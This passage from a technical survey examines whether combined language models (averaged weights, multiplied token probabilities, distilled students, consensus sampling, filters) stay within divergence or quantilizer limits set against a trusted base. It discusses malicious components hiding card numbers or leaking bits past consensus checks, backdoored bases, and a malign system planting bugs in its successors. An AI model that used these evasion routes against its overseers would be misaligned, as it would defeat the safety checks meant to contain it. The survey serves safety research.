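where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the weights affect the base's probabilities. This is a squared distance, so averaging cannot raise it above the parts' average. If the two changes have unrelated effects on the output and equal divergences, averaging halves the divergence. But trained policies are often tens of nats from their base, and nothing guarantees that the approximation is accurate at that distance.

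### Distillation from several teachers

A developer can also train one new model, the student, to imitate several specialists. The order of the two policies in the KL divergence determines how the student behaves.

DeepSeek-V4's student was trained to minimize its own divergence from the teachers, Σ wi·KL(π‖πi). Ideally, a student trained this way becomes the teachers' geometric mean. If training corrects each token separately and ignores how an early token affects later ones, the student approaches the token-by-token product instead. With the two headache advisers as teachers, that student would recommend morphine half the time.

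If the student instead minimizes Σ wi·KL(πi‖π), with the order reversed, the result is a mixture of the teachers. A developer does this by collecting texts from all the teachers and training the student to predict them. The ideal student behaves as if it picked one teacher at the start of each text, so it stays within any KL budget that all the teachers meet. With the same two teachers, it would match the base exactly.

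These results apply to a perfectly trained student. In practice, a student may blend its teachers' predictions at prefixes that are rare in the teachers' texts, so its divergence from the original base still needs measuring.

### A bound that depends on the largest reward

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proves a limit on how far a combined policy can diverge from its base. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward and requires the others only to pass a threshold. This follows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, that people often settle for "good enough" on most goals. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 judged more than 90% of responses harmless once their harmlessness score reached −12, on a scale from −36 to 0, so raising the score further would have gained little.

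At each token, the method multiplies the starting policy's probabilities by

exp( Σ λi·Qi / β1 )

and rescales. Qi is the expected final value of reward i if the model writes that token next. The main reward has λ1 = 1, and each other λi is a multiplier that grows when its threshold is hard to meet. If rewards lie between 0 and rmax, the theorem states that

KL(combined‖base) ≤ (1/α + T/β1) · Λ · rmax,

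where T is the number of tokens, α is the penalty used to train the starting policy, β1 is the penalty used during generation, and Λ is the largest possible size of the multipliers.

The proof in the paper's appendix has 1/(β1·T) where the theorem has T/β1, but a direct argument supports the theorem's version. Because rewards are never negative, rescaling can only lower the multiplied probabilities. Each token's probability therefore rises by a factor of at most exp(Σλi·rmax/β1), and these factors multiply over T tokens. The starting policy contributes a further factor of at most exp(rmax/α). The resulting bound caps the probability ratio of every text, which is stronger than a KL budget. However, this argument uses the sum of the multipliers, while the paper uses the length of the multiplier vector, which can be smaller. Using the length fails if several rewards can be near their maximum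 together.

The limit is very loose for long texts. For 500 tokens, with rewards between 0 and 1, both penalties equal to 1 and multipliers that sum to 2, it is 1,001 nats. Applying the R²/8 bound for limited-range rewards at each token lowers this to 251 nats, which is still far too large to ensure that rare harms stay rare. The multipliers can also be large. The paper limits them to a gap in the objective divided by the margin by which some policy can clear every threshold, so halving that margin doubles the limit on the multipliers.

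The algorithm in the experiments also considers only ten candidate tokens at a time, which the theorem doesn't cover. If those ten have 90% of the probability, discarding the rest can add about 0.105 nats per token to the KL divergence, or 53 nats over 500 tokens.

The experiments measured answer quality, not divergence. GPT-4 compared each method's answers to a dataset of safety-related questions with a baseline model's. SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% better than that of Shi and colleagues' method. The thresholds were set so that SITAlign would win or tie on harmlessness about half the time. Shi and colleagues' method scored higher on harmlessness, so which method is better depends on how much harmlessness beyond the threshold matters.

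### Measured divergence from the base

Ramé and colleagues measured the KL divergence of combined models in their WARP experiments. They trained copies of Gemma 7B, a Google language model, to be better conversational agents, then merged the copies' weights in two ways.

Plain averaging shortens the distance from the starting weights. The copies' changes were nearly at right angles to one another, so the average of two copies was about 71% as far from the start as either one. Spherical averaging keeps the full distance by following an arc instead of a straight line.

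Plain averaging consistently lowered the KL divergence from the base, and merging more copies tended to lower it further. Spherical averaging produced higher reward but slightly increased the divergence. These results roughly match the local approximation, which predicts that plain averaging should reduce the divergence and spherical averaging should leave it about the same.

The researchers then moved the merged model partway back toward its starting weights. The divergence fell proportionally faster than the reward, so the resulting models had better trade-offs between reward and divergence than those from the original training runs. Repeating the process improved the results again, although performance in comparisons with other models stopped improving after the third round.

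This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it comes from a favourable case. In the main experiments, the copies all trained on the same reward and differed only in the order of their prompts. Policies trained for conflicting goals could interact much less smoothly. The copies also had no fixed limit on their divergence from the base. Each copy's KL penalty was measured against a running average of its own recent weights, so it could drift away from the base as training went on.

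A KL figure also depends on the reference model. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* (Chegini, 2024) uses an average of several models as the reference during training and reports that this allows larger deviations and higher rewards on three open models. A small divergence from such an average doesn't guarantee a small divergence from the original base model.

### Reward and safety are separate measurements

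Combined models often earn high rewards. Rame and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to compare averaging weights with training directly on weighted sums of two rewards. They scored each method by how far its best trade-offs fell short of an ideal point, so lower scores are better. On news summaries, averaging scored 0.367 and direct training scored 0.340. On Reddit summaries, averaging scored 1.176 and direct training scored 1.186. Averaging worked less well when the rewards conflicted, which they suggest is because training for opposed rewards pushes the weights further apart.

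Shi and colleagues found that multiplying token probabilities gave 12.8% more reward overall than averaging weights when three objectives counted equally. *MapReduce LoRA* (2025) extends weight merging to image and video generators. For one image model, blending the human-preference specialist 60:40 with the prompt-following specialist raised its prompt-following score from 0.76 to 0.83. Its preference score fell from 23.4 to 22.7, but was still above the base model's 21.8.

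None of these gains shows that a combined model is close to its base, because over-optimizing a flawed reward also produces high scores.

When models are combined, safety scores can change differently from other scores. Shi and colleagues combined three models that specialized in code, safety and general quality. On Toxigen, a test of toxic output where lower scores are better, the three models scored 5, 0 and 1.1. An equal combination scored 0.01 on Toxigen but 22 on coding, which was lower than any of the three models alone (42, 26 and 27). A combination weighted towards the code model scored 0.58 on Toxigen and 45 on coding.

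They also tried negative powers. One model was trained on examples of better answers and the other on examples of safer ones. The first model alone scored −8.26 for harmlessness. Raising it to the power 2 and the safer model to the power −1 lowered the score to −11.96, and powers of 5 and −4 lowered it to −14.88. With powers of 5 and −4, the combined model gave enthusiastic advice about burning down a house. Averaging the weights with the same coefficients produced only the word "Start", over and over. So a developer can make a combination less safe by giving a negative power to a model trained for safety.

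The table shows what the main results of each study cover.

| Study | How it combines | KL from base | Reward or quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rame and colleagues (rewarded soups) | Averages weights | No | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Multiplies each token | No | Yes | Example answers only |
| Shi and colleagues | Multiplies each token | No | Yes | Toxicity and harmlessness |
| Ramé and colleagues (WARP) | Averages weights | Measured | Yes | No |
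| *MapReduce LoRA* | Averages weights | No | Yes | No |
| *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* | Multiplies each token | Bound only | Yes | Harmlessness |

None of these studies sets a KL budget for the parts, checks that they meet it and then measures the combination, so they don't show whether combined language models stay within a budget that their parts meet. The slight increase from spherical averaging comes closest to showing a combination that exceeds the budget. The numerical examples prove that such failures can occur, but how often they occur in trained language models is unknown.

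The missing experiment would take little compute. A developer could estimate the combined model's KL divergence from the base model by generating texts from the combined model, adding up the log ratio of its probability to the base model's at each token, and averaging the totals across texts. If combining has made some rare text common, that text will appear in ordinary samples and raise the average.

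Shi and colleagues' method always picks the highest-scoring token, but they could still compute its divergence from the base model using the base's probability for each answer. Most of that divergence would come from the lack of randomness, so sampling from the same combined probabilities would better test the effect of the multiplication.

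## Proposals to build mild optimizers from bounded parts

A mild optimizer pursues a goal without pushing it to extremes, as a quantilizer does. Several researchers have proposed building one from smaller systems, or splitting its work into smaller choices. The hope rests on three premises:

- Each part stays within a limit measured against a trusted base.
- The combined system stays within the same limit, or one that is not much looser.
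- The combined system is more capable than any of its parts.

A developer can guarantee the first by design, for instance by making every part a quantilizer. The other two are in tension. A q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any policy with a density-ratio cap of 1/q, so if a combined system inherits that cap, it can't score higher on a utility function than a single q-quantilizer using that function.

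For the two 1% quantilizers whose proxies make independent mistakes, the base picks a good outcome 0.5% of the time. Each quantilizer picks one 50% of the time, which is the most any policy can achieve if it makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as the base does. Their product does better only by exceeding that cap, making some outcomes 199 times as likely.

Combining policies can still help. If every specialist meets a limit on every prompt, a router that sends each prompt to a suitable specialist also meets that limit, and it handles a wider range of prompts than any single specialist. A combination might also evaluate outcomes more accurately than its parts, or find good plans with less computation.

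### Recursive quantilizers

A quantilizer needs a utility function and a base distribution under which catastrophes are rare, and people may be unable to write down either. In 2018 Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, suggested learning the safe distribution, with a second quantilizer limiting the search for it, a third limiting the second's search, and so on. *Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2020) gives a formal model, and *Recursive Quantilizers II* (Demski, 2020) revises it.

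In the revised version, the quantilizers choose among question-answering systems.

1. People supply a distribution over such systems that they consider safe, and a function that scores them.
2. A quantilizer samples from the top fraction of that distribution.
3. The next round draws two systems independently from the previous round's results. One supplies a new scoring function and the other a new safe distribution, and a quantilizer uses both to pick a new system.
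4. The rounds continue until another one would change nothing.

A system from the tenth round sits at the top of a tree of 1,023 quantilizing steps, 512 of them in the first round. No system evaluates itself, so an independently chosen system has a chance to catch its mistakes. Running the whole tree would be far too slow, so each round would train an efficient approximation of its results for the next round to sample from.

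Demski's main objection is that repeating a quantilizing step weakens the bound on risk until there is no bound at all. If a catastrophe has probability c under the safe distribution, a single step causes it with probability at most c/q.

In a tree this happens quickly. Suppose c is one in a million and q is 0.01, so that each step has a risk of at most one in 10,000, and suppose a bad system ruins everything built on it. After k rounds the total risk is at most (2^k − 1)·c/q. This bound is about 10% after ten rounds and above 1 after fourteen.

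Demski also sketches a reply in which each round should, with overwhelming probability, produce better scoring functions and safer distributions. The next round could then detect catastrophes that the previous one could only hedge against. If the risk per round fell fast enough, the total risk could stay negligible, though Demski doesn't see how to show that the improvement would be large enough.

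Reducing the risk per step in later rounds is not enough to keep the total risk low, because the number of early steps keeps growing. If each step had half the risk of a step in the round before, the total after ten rounds would drop only from 10.2% to 6.8%. Later rounds also have to repair earlier mistakes. Suppose one bad input spoils the result with probability ρ. Each result has two inputs, so while the risk of a bad result is small, each round multiplies that risk by about 2ρ and adds c/q. If ρ is 1/4, the total never exceeds about twice c/q, however many rounds there are, but if ρ is above 1/2, it keeps growing. So the reply works if the process produces a good result more than half the time when one of its inputs is bad.

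Demski has doubts about this. If a poor scoring function is chosen by chance, it leads the next quantilizer to choose a bad system, which then supplies a scoring function or a safe distribution for the following round. Nothing in the scheme necessarily corrects these errors. There may be a region in which each round improves on the last, but the first safe distribution would have to land inside it with very high probability.

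Wrong values can also be as coherent as the right ones. If one system in a million is good enough, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to find it. If one system in a thousand is coherent but catastrophic, c/q is 1,000, so the guarantee gives no protection even in the first round.

*Learning Normativity* describes a further danger in the earlier model, where people correct the process by giving feedback on the systems it settles on. A malign system in the first round could pick harmless-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear from later rounds. The bugs would remain, and feedback against the malign system would have no effect because that system would already be gone.

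The efficient approximations add risk too. An approximation within 0.01 nats of a round's true results can raise an outcome's probability from 0.000001 to 0.0016. Each approximation would therefore need its own cap.

A comment under the second post suggests sampling new systems only from the neighbourhood of the current one, and stopping when a round can't produce a clear improvement. The scheme then needs catastrophic changes to be rare near a good system, which is easier to satisfy than needing good systems to be common overall. But "near" is hard to define, because a system could answer almost every question as before but recommend that its successor reverse its values. Sampling near the latest system also re-bases the scheme each round, so small steps can add up to a large change. The comment also suggests making each round halve the estimated chance of catastrophe, but the earlier systems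 make those estimates, and one bad estimate could undo the rest.

Both posts are theoretical, so the gain in capability is as uncertain as the safety. Demski concludes that quantilizers may be the wrong starting point.

### Planning one piece at a time

Jeremy Gillen's proposal splits up the plan instead of the system. *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) starts from a mildly optimizing policy over complete plans. The policy multiplies each plan's base probability by a weight L and rescales. Gillen defines q as the base's average of L divided by the largest L, which gives a cap of 1/q:

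π(x) = π0(x)·L(x) / E_π0[L] ≤ π0(x)/q.

For a quantilizer, L is 1 in the top fraction and 0 elsewhere, so q has its usual meaning. Gillen sets q according to how reliable the utility estimate is on ordinary behaviour, so a less reliable estimate leads to milder optimization.

Choosing a whole plan at once is impractical because an agent has to react to its environment and good long plans are hard to generate in one go. Gillen's planner draws the first action with the probability it has under the whole-plan policy, then the second given the first, and so on. It may also choose actions in another order, such as backwards from the goal. If every conditional probability is exact, the finished plans have the intended distribution and keep the cap of 1/q, whereas the caps multiply if each action is quantilized separately.

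The conditional probabilities are the hard part. For a quantilizer over whole plans, the first action a should have probability

π(a) = π0(a)·h(a)/q,

where h(a) is the chance that the base, having started with a, would go on to complete a plan in the top fraction. Suppose each of two steps adds a utility between 0 and 1, uniformly under the base, and the planner keeps the top 1% of plans. A plan then needs a total above 1.859. After a perfect first step, the second can fall anywhere in its top 14%. After a first step worth 0.9, the second must fall in its top 4%. The planner has to know this before it chooses the first step.

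Charlie Steiner, commenting on Gillen's post, raised the classic problem that individually likely actions can form a very unlikely plan. An exact factorization would avoid this problem, but Steiner suspected that exact factorizations are rare. Gillen hoped to prove that some approximate factorizations leave q unchanged or nearly unchanged, but had not yet worked on the proof. Gillen suggested that if the factorization had to be nearly exact, rejection sampling could correct the errors, since the planner can compute how probable a finished plan should be.

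Small errors matter in long plans because they multiply. If each action's probability is at most 1.1 times what it should be, a cap of 100 can grow to about 11,700 over 50 actions.

Rejection sampling can work very well on short plans. In the bank example with six checks, quantilizing each check at 0.1 is a crude approximation to quantilizing whole plans at 0.1, and it makes skipping all six 100,000 times too likely. Its worst error in the other direction is on plans with exactly one skip, which should be 1.61 times as likely as it makes them. The planner therefore accepts each proposed plan with probability

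(correct probability) / (1.61 × proposed probability).

It needs 1.61 proposals per accepted plan on average. It accepts only about six in a million of the proposed plans that skip everything, which lowers the chance of such a plan from 10^−6 to the correct 10^−11.

The number of proposals needed grows with the length of the plan, just as the errors do. With a mismatch of 1.1 per action, the planner needs about 117 proposals for 50 actions and about 5 × 10^20 for 500. It also has to know the worst mismatch in advance and finish the plan before acting, because it can't reject an action it has already taken.

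For moderate caps, a simpler method is to draw whole plans from the base and keep the first one that lands in the top fraction q. This takes about 1/q draws however long the plans are, so a cap of 100 requires about 100 draws. Factoring saves a lot of computation only when q is tiny, and the 1/q guarantee is then weak.

An exact factored planner does inherit the cap, but it is the same policy as the whole-plan quantilizer, so it saves computation without being more capable. Gillen separately worries that a quantilizer might build a successor that maximizes. The cap makes that at most 1/q times as likely as under the base, but doesn't limit what the successor does once it is built.

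### Consensus sampling

Recursive quantilizers and factored planning both assume that every part behaves as designed. Consensus sampling, proposed by Kalai and colleagues, instead assumes that s of its k parts are safe, and it doesn't require knowing which ones. It runs for at most R rounds, each with three steps.

1. Pick a part at random and draw a candidate output from it.
2. Compute the candidate's probability under every part.
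3. Accept the candidate with probability equal to the average of its s smallest probabilities divided by the average of all k.

The system abstains if it accepts no candidate in any round. An output that only one part favours has a high average probability across the parts, but its lowest probabilities are very small, so the system almost always rejects it.

The main theorem bounds the chance of harm by R times the average risk of the s safest parts, whatever counts as harm. Kalai and colleagues call this R-robustness. In one round, the chance of drawing an output y is the average of the probabilities that the k parts assign to it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability gives the chance of drawing and accepting y, which is the average of the s smallest of those probabilities. Summed over all harmful outputs, this is at most the average risk of any s parts, including the safest s. Over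 R rounds, the chance of harm is at most R times that average risk.

Now suppose that s of the parts are q-quantilizers with the same base. A harm with probability p under the base has probability at most p/q under each of them, so for the combined system

π(harm) ≤ R·p/q.

For single outputs, this gives a cap of R/q. The other parts can be anything, even malicious. Starting from KL budgets gives a much weaker bound. With a budget of 4.6 nats, a one-in-a-million harm can have a probability of 0.38 in each part, so the bound exceeds 1 after only three rounds.

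The drawback is abstention, which happens with probability exactly (1 − Z)^R. Z is found by averaging the s smallest probabilities that the parts assign to each output, then summing these averages over all outputs. With two parts and s = 1, Z is the sum over outputs of the smaller of the two probabilities. The table applies this formula to two 1% quantilizers over a million outcomes, with R = 10.

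| Shared outcomes | Z | Chance of abstaining | Largest increase over base | Largest increase under the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 100 times | 100 times |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 200 times | 200 times |
| 100 | 0.01 | 90% | 960 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 99.9% | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | none | undefined |

With one shared outcome, the system abstains 99.9% of the time and returns the shared outcome the other 0.1%. That is ten times as often as either quantilizer alone returns it, though far less often than the product does. A user who repeats the request until the system answers will always get the shared outcome, because asking again has the same effect as raising R.

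A developer with a trusted base could have the system follow the base whenever it would otherwise abstain. This adds at most 1 to the cap, making it 1,001 in the example, and the divergence from the base is 0.006 nats. However, the system follows the base 99.9% of the time, so it does little optimization.

Kalai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the same parts can reduce both the worst-case multiple of risk and the chance of abstaining. Their limit on abstention is useful only if a majority of the parts are safe and overlap. With three parts, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the system abstains at most 35% of the time with 10 rounds and at most 1% with 44.

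Two small experiments tested the method. In the first, the outputs were strings of 64 bits. One safe source was uniform, another made each bit a 1 with probability 0.52, and an unsafe source put a secret of 1 to 16 bits in its strings. Over 20,000 trials per setting, the method suppressed longer secrets more strongly and abstained less often when given more rounds. There was little reason to suppress a one-bit secret, since a random string contains it half the time.

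The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each of its images. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one in 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

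Given the small sample, those results roughly match the theory, which predicts 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. But the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third source gave its own image a probability of 1. This is about as easy as a test can be, and the paper presents it as a sanity check. Thirty prompts without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%.

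The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, and Kalai and colleagues warn that risk may accumulate over repeated use. By their bound, a malicious part can leak at most log2(R + 1) bits per answer. This is about 3.5 bits when R = 10, so a 67-bit card number could in principle leak across about 20 answers.

### Successors that answer more often

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026, first posted in December 2025) removes the abstentions. Its method, reliable consensus sampling, runs the same R rounds but stores the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it keeps up to s candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the probabilities the parts assign to it, leaving out the s lowest, and returns the candidate with the largest total. This is meant to stop a malicious part from blocking good outputs by giving them very low probabilities.

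The new risk bound is

R·(average risk of the s safest parts) + (1 − Z)^R·ρ,

where ρ is now the chance that this last step returns something harmful. Cui and colleagues treat the second term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows. That requires R to be much larger than 1/Z. With the two quantilizers that share one outcome, getting (1 − Z)^R down to 1% takes about 46,000 rounds. If each part causes some harm once in 10,000 outputs, the first term is then above 4.

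If all the parts are q-quantilizers, the cap is still R/q, because the system can only return one of at most R draws from an even mixture whose cap is 1/q. But an unbounded part can make the system unsafe. Suppose two safe parts are identical and spread their probability over many outputs, while a third always produces a disaster that the safe parts almost never produce. With s = 2 and two rounds, ordinary consensus sampling abstains 25% of the time and almost never returns the disaster. The new method returns the disaster 22% of the time, because its last step favours whichever output is most probable under some part. With four rounds the figure is 3.7%.

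The paper's experiments built the safe parts from the outputs of three Qwen models on two sets of harmful requests, and simulated the unsafe parts by perturbing those distributions. The "safe rate" is the share of requests answered by a safe part, so abstentions lower it.

| Setting and method | Answer from a safe part | Abstained | Answer from an unsafe part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority, consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
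| Unsafe minority, new method | 82.9% | 0 | 17.1% |
| Colluding unsafe parts, consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Colluding unsafe parts, new method | 67.9% | 0 | 32.1% |

The new method is much more useful, and a larger share of its answers comes from safe parts. But it also passes on about twice as many answers from unsafe parts per request. Whether the gains outweigh this increase depends on how much harm a refusal does compared with a bad answer. For the harms that motivate these methods, a refusal usually does little harm by comparison.

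Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, tested consensus sampling on fine-tuned language models that share a base. They trained two models to end every answer with a joke, and trained each to begin its answers with a word that only it used. Because the opening words differed, the models never agreed on a whole answer, and consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests.

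In another test, five of six models were trained on harmful medical advice and one on harmless advice. Consensus sampling, with s = 1 and up to 20 rounds, answered 89 of 320 medical requests, and two of those answers gave bad advice. It also answered 97 of 320 non-medical questions, none of them badly.

Their own method looks for agreement one token at a time. One version takes the smallest probability that any model gives each token and rescales, like the minimum construction in near access-free models. The other compares each model with the base. If every model raised a token's probability, it uses the smallest increase, and if every model lowered it, the smallest decrease. Otherwise it uses the base's probability. It then rescales the results. Both versions answered all 320 medical requests. The minimum rule gave bad advice in 22 and the base-relative rule in 5, compared with 43 for averaging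 the models' weights.

For a single choice, the base-relative rule has a guarantee that products lack. Suppose one part has a cap of c and the others are arbitrary.

1. Before rescaling, no score is above c times the base probability. A score exceeds the base only where every part raised the outcome, and it then equals the smallest of their probabilities.
2. Where the capped part lowered an outcome, the score is at least that part's probability. Elsewhere it is at least the base probability, and so at least 1/c times the part's probability.
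3. The scores therefore sum to at least 1/c, and rescaling multiplies them by at most c.

The result has a cap of c² however much the parts overlap, and the rule never abstains. For the two quantilizers that share one outcome in a million, the rule picks that outcome 0.5% of the time instead of always, and its divergence from the base is 3.9 nats, within the parts' limit of 4.6. The caps still multiply over many tokens, so this argument offers little protection for long texts.

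Narang and colleagues then trained a single new model, the student, on the answers this rule produced. On a test of recognising what a user wants, students scored 86.4% to 87.5%, compared with 85.3% to 87.2% for the models they learned from and 65.8% for the base model. When three of the four source models had learned to give bad medical advice, the student gave it in 2 of 80 answers. Requiring only three of the four models to agree raised this to 36 of 80, because the three bad models could then outvote the good one.

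This is encouraging evidence that agreement can remove a fault and keep a shared skill. It doesn't show that the combined model outperforms the source models, since their accuracies are about the same. The source models had no cap or KL budget, so the experiment doesn't test whether the combined model inherits such bounds.

### Bounding the finished system

A developer can also combine the parts in any way at all and put the limit on the result. Suppose the combined policy is π and the system can compute the probability of a finished output under both π and the base. It draws an output x from π and accepts it with probability

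min(1, c·π0(x)/π(x)).

If the system rejects x, it returns a fresh output from the base policy π0. Accepted outputs contribute at most c·π0(x) to the probability of x, and the fallback adds at most π0(x), so the total is at most (c + 1)·π0(x). The system always returns an output, and this bound holds whether or not the parts overlap or are safe. For the product that always picks an outcome with a base probability of one in a million, setting c = 99 reduces that outcome's probability to about one in 10,000.

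Filtering the product loses little capability beyond the loss due to the cap. With the two proxies that make independent mistakes, filtering at c = 99 gives a good outcome 49.7% of the time, just below the 50% maximum under a cap of 100. A developer could reach 50% by ranking outcomes on both proxies together and quantilizing once at q = 0.01.

This gives up most of the optimization that current training provides. Trained language models are often tens of nats from their base. If an answer's log ratio is 20 nats, the filter at c = 99 accepts it about twice in ten million draws, and users would nearly always get the base model's answer. The same limit applies to any system with that cap, however a developer builds it. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the system can't solve it more than once in 10,000.

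Recursive quantilizers would reach this ceiling immediately. A designer could let later rounds improve the scoring function but always sample from the original human-approved distribution. The final choice would then have a risk of at most c/q however many rounds came before, where c is again the chance of catastrophe. But if that distribution produces a good enough system only once in a billion draws, multiplying that chance by at most 100 leaves it no higher than one in ten million. Demski wants later rounds to improve the distribution because people are unlikely to supply a good one.

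Kalai and colleagues' suggestion for getting more overlap has the same limit. Developers could steer large models towards the outputs of a small model that is unlikely to hide anything, restricted to valid answers such as correct proofs. If the small model writes a valid proof once in a million attempts, the restricted version has a cap of a million.

The filter also requires running the base model alongside the combined one. An agent can't discard an action after taking it, so it would need a running limit on its steps. A malicious part can still exploit whatever deviation the cap allows, which is about 6.6 bits per answer for a cap of 100.

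Most importantly, the filter depends entirely on the base, so if the base has a backdoor, every limit measured against it allows the backdoor. Consensus sampling needs only some of the models to be safe, and nobody has to know which ones. A developer who can't confirm that any particular model is safe therefore has a reason to accept the abstentions.
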